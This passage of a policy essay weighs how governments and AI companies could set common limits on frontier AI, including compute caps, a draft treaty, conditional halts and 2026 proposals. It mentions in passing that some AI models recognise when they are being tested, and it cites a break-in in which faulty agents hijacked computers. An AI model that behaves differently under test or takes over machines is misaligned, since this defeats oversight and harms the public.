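A simple example shows how much this answer assumes. Suppose four companies are each about to take a step with an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 18.5 percent. If one company stops and the others carry on, the chance falls to 14.3 percent. To keep it at 18.5 percent, the risk from each remaining company would have to rise from 5 to 6.6 percent, perhaps because they no longer benefited from the first company's safety research, and that is a large increase to assume without evidence.

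The answer is stronger for a company that is much safer than its rivals. If its own step carries a 2 percent risk and each rival's carries 5 percent, the total risk is 16 percent. If the company stopped, a rise in each rival's risk to about 5.6 percent would cancel the benefit. The argument therefore appeals most to a company that thinks it is the careful one, and the rivals in Tan's model may all think that.

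It also leaves out how each company's example influences the others. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic when it introduced its framework, so they might also follow when Anthropic relaxes one.

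Anthropic agrees that companies shouldn't be the final judges of their own safety. It recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. But Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

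## How could governments and rival companies set a common limit?

Companies that won't stop alone might accept a limit that also binds their rivals. Nobody knows where the danger threshold is, so governments and companies would have to limit something they can measure, and set the limit low enough that they expect the danger to lie above it.

### What could a limit measure?

Training computation is the easiest thing to check. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can calculate the total for a training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, so an inspector can stop a forbidden run before the model exists.

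But computation is only a rough guide to capability, and any fixed limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year as methods improve. After two years, a fixed limit would therefore allow a model as capable as one that needs nine times that much computation today. Training totals also leave out the extra computation that customers can use on each question. A limit can also be too strict, since a huge program that only forecasts the weather might exceed it without endangering anyone.

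A limit on tested capability would target what people fear more directly. But inspectors can test only a model that already exists, so they would discover a violation after the developer had built the forbidden system. A limit set too high might miss a dangerous model, while one set too low might ban a model that answers exam questions well but can't carry out a long plan. Tests also go out of date as models reach the top score, and penalties give developers a reason to keep scores low. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and some AI models already recognise tests without being programmed to.

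A limit on the speed of progress would slow companies down without stopping them. If the danger threshold were three doublings of capability away and companies doubled capability every six months, they would reach it in 18 months. A limit of one doubling a year would give safety researchers three years, which would be enough if they needed two but not if they needed ten. If they needed only one, the limit would delay the benefits of AI unnecessarily. Speed is also hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration depended heavily on the method of analysis, so a company and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether the company had broken the limit.

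OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. This makes some sense, because people have to supervise the systems. But models outdo everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so whether a model exceeded the limit would depend on how an inspector weighed the tasks. Like a ban on superintelligence, the limit could be too high to take effect in time. It would be too low if it banned a specialised drug-design program because no chemist could match it. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, the limit would also loosen as people came to depend on those tools, even though they might be getting worse at supervising AI without them.

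### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (FLOP). The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶. Their main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on January 1, 2027.

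These figures trigger duties and don't cap capability. A developer that carries out the duties may still train a model with a thousand times as much computation. The laws could also gradually miss the models they were meant to cover. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP three years later using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the figures in all three laws.

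### A draft treaty with a hard cap

In November 2025, Scher and other governance researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the American ones. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

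Developers had passed this cap before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either model, and neither has caused a catastrophe, so the cap is well below the suspected danger. Like Yudkowsky and Soares with their eight-chip limit, Scher and colleagues deliberately leave a margin of safety because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Training methods would also keep improving until the treaty took effect, so a model trained at the cap then might be much more capable than one trained at the cap today.

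Stopping early would also make enforcement easier. Training a powerful model takes many chips in one place, but running a finished one takes far fewer. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, the coalition would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

The coalition would track AI chips to detect forbidden training. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed a million billion useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training but would take a long time to break the cap.

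Finding the chips that companies and governments already own would be harder than counting new ones, which come from only a few factories. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for them through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether owners were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

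The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise undo the cap. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two thirds a year, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at that rate. Research on specialised uses such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

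To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Interviews and whistleblowing would be less effective now. METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, which suggests that a secret project could manage with fewer human researchers who might expose it. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so chip monitoring would still detect some of the work.

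Against a country that broke the treaty openly, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. As a last resort, its members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They might have little time, because sanctions usually take months to have an effect. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they use today. The draft treaty would leave the chips in place, so it depends heavily on a credible threat to act within days.

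The halt might last for decades. It could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they worked on, and experts agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

### A treaty that waits for a sign

Governments could instead agree now to halt development later if certain signs of danger appear. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed such a conditional treaty in 2025. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause the developers' work if the risks were unacceptable.

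Two governments that disagree about the danger could both sign a treaty that requires a halt only if an agreed warning sign appears. Suppose a halt would cost each of them $1 trillion. A government that sees a 5 percent chance of the sign appearing would expect to lose $50 billion by signing, compared with the full $1 trillion under an immediate halt. A government that sees an 80 percent chance would get a halt in the circumstances that worry it.

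But the signatories would have to agree on what counts as a sign, and then on whether it had appeared. Anthropic and METR struggled to agree on whether the company had reached its own trigger level for research acceleration, and rival governments would have stronger motives to disagree.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a warning sign before halting development. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so the halt could come too late. Meanwhile, companies would buy more chips and governments might build secret data centres, which would make a later halt harder to verify. Governments would also need time to confirm the sign and enforce a halt. If that took nine months and a company produced a stronger model every three months, it would produce three more models before the halt, or six if progress doubled in speed. The sign would therefore have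 to appear several models before the danger, and choosing one that early requires some idea of where the danger threshold is.

As a compromise, governments could build the monitoring system now and decide about a halt later. Registering chips, training inspectors and developing tamper-resistant hardware would cost a tiny fraction of what a halt would. The hardest decision would remain, but if governments chose a halt, they could carry it out quickly.

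### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

AI company employees asked for roughly this in July, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't specify a limit or who would enforce it.

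In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

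His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

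Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second is harder because, as Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The three steps identify possible checkers, including METR, but do not set a permitted rate of progress.

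In November Amodei proposed principles for US legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and to leave companies' existing legal liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so a law that made everyone copy them would not satisfy him.

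The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

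Two proposals appeared on November 30. In one, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted these limits even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes beyond the usual argument, in which reliable alignment would remove the danger.

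The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

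OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, another form of the text-prediction scores that it and Anthropic have already published. Perplexity is therefore a practical measure, but it is a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicted the next word less accurately than even small language models of the time, so AI passed people on this measure years ago. Companies would have to choose a limit by looking at what models with different scores can do. They would also need a shared set of hidden test passages, because a developer near the limit would benefit if its model predicted them badly.

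On the same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. The compact has no numerical limit or enforcer yet, but Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

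Burnham acted partly on a letter from the institute, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but said it was highly uncertain about this conclusion (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him somebody needed to intervene.

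China would also have to agree to a global limit. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but in early October The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump opposed further cooperation. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Even if both countries kept humans involved in those decisions, that would not limit how capable a model could be.

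### How could someone get around a limit?

A cheater could spread forbidden training across many small sites. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 3,200 H100s, at a cost of roughly $100 million. These could be split into 200 clusters of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. To catch this, governments could watch for large purchases. Training would be slower because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, and the cheater would have to keep people at all 200 sites quiet. A determined government might still manage this, so the draft relies on spies and whistleblowers as well as chip counts.

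Embedded evaluators could reveal other kinds of cheating, but as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would help only if rivals learned of the cheating soon enough. Companies have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. An international inspector could announce whether a company had complied without publishing the details, but the other companies would have to trust the inspector.

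Honest companies could weaken a computation limit too, because a law that stopped them from using more chips would give them an even stronger reason to look for methods that used fewer. Regulators could respond by lowering the limit every year. To hold capability steady at the current rate of improvement, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after a little over four. This is simpler than banning research, but the limit would soon cover work in ordinary university laboratories, and a breakthrough like the transformer could raise capability faster than the schedule allowed for. Scher and colleagues make a reasonable case that a long halt needs restrictions on research, but a slowdown of a year or two could probably work without them.

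### Who would benefit from a limit?

A limit can protect the companies already ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is boasting of a possible $30 trillion market while its chief executive proposes rules for the industry. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by exempting smaller developers, as California and New York do with revenue cutoffs. But a small company with an efficient method might still build a dangerous model.

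Companies would also prefer different kinds of limit depending on whether they are ahead or behind. Suppose a leading company has a capability score of 100 and its rival has 80. If a speed limit lets both improve by 10 percent a year, the rival will always be 20 percent behind, so the leader would prefer that limit. The rival would prefer a fixed cap of, say, 120, because it could draw level within five years.

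Countries have the same conflict. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead, and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. This makes pacing more acceptable in Washington, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt "cedes the U.S. technological lead", which gives China more reason to join but makes the halt harder for American politicians to support. A workable agreement would probably have to offer China something in return for staying behind, such as access to AI services or a share of the profits.

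The last objection is that enforcing a limit could concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would at first take charge of monitoring large collections of AI chips and tracking the people who know how to build advanced AI. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that carrying on as now is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They suggest giving inspectors narrow powers and having several countries supervise them.

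Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, people would live with the extra surveillance for years before it prevented anything. Governments could limit that burden by having the inspectors' powers expire unless the treaty's members voted to renew them. But a country that wanted to leave the treaty would then know what date to prepare for, and would still have its data centres.
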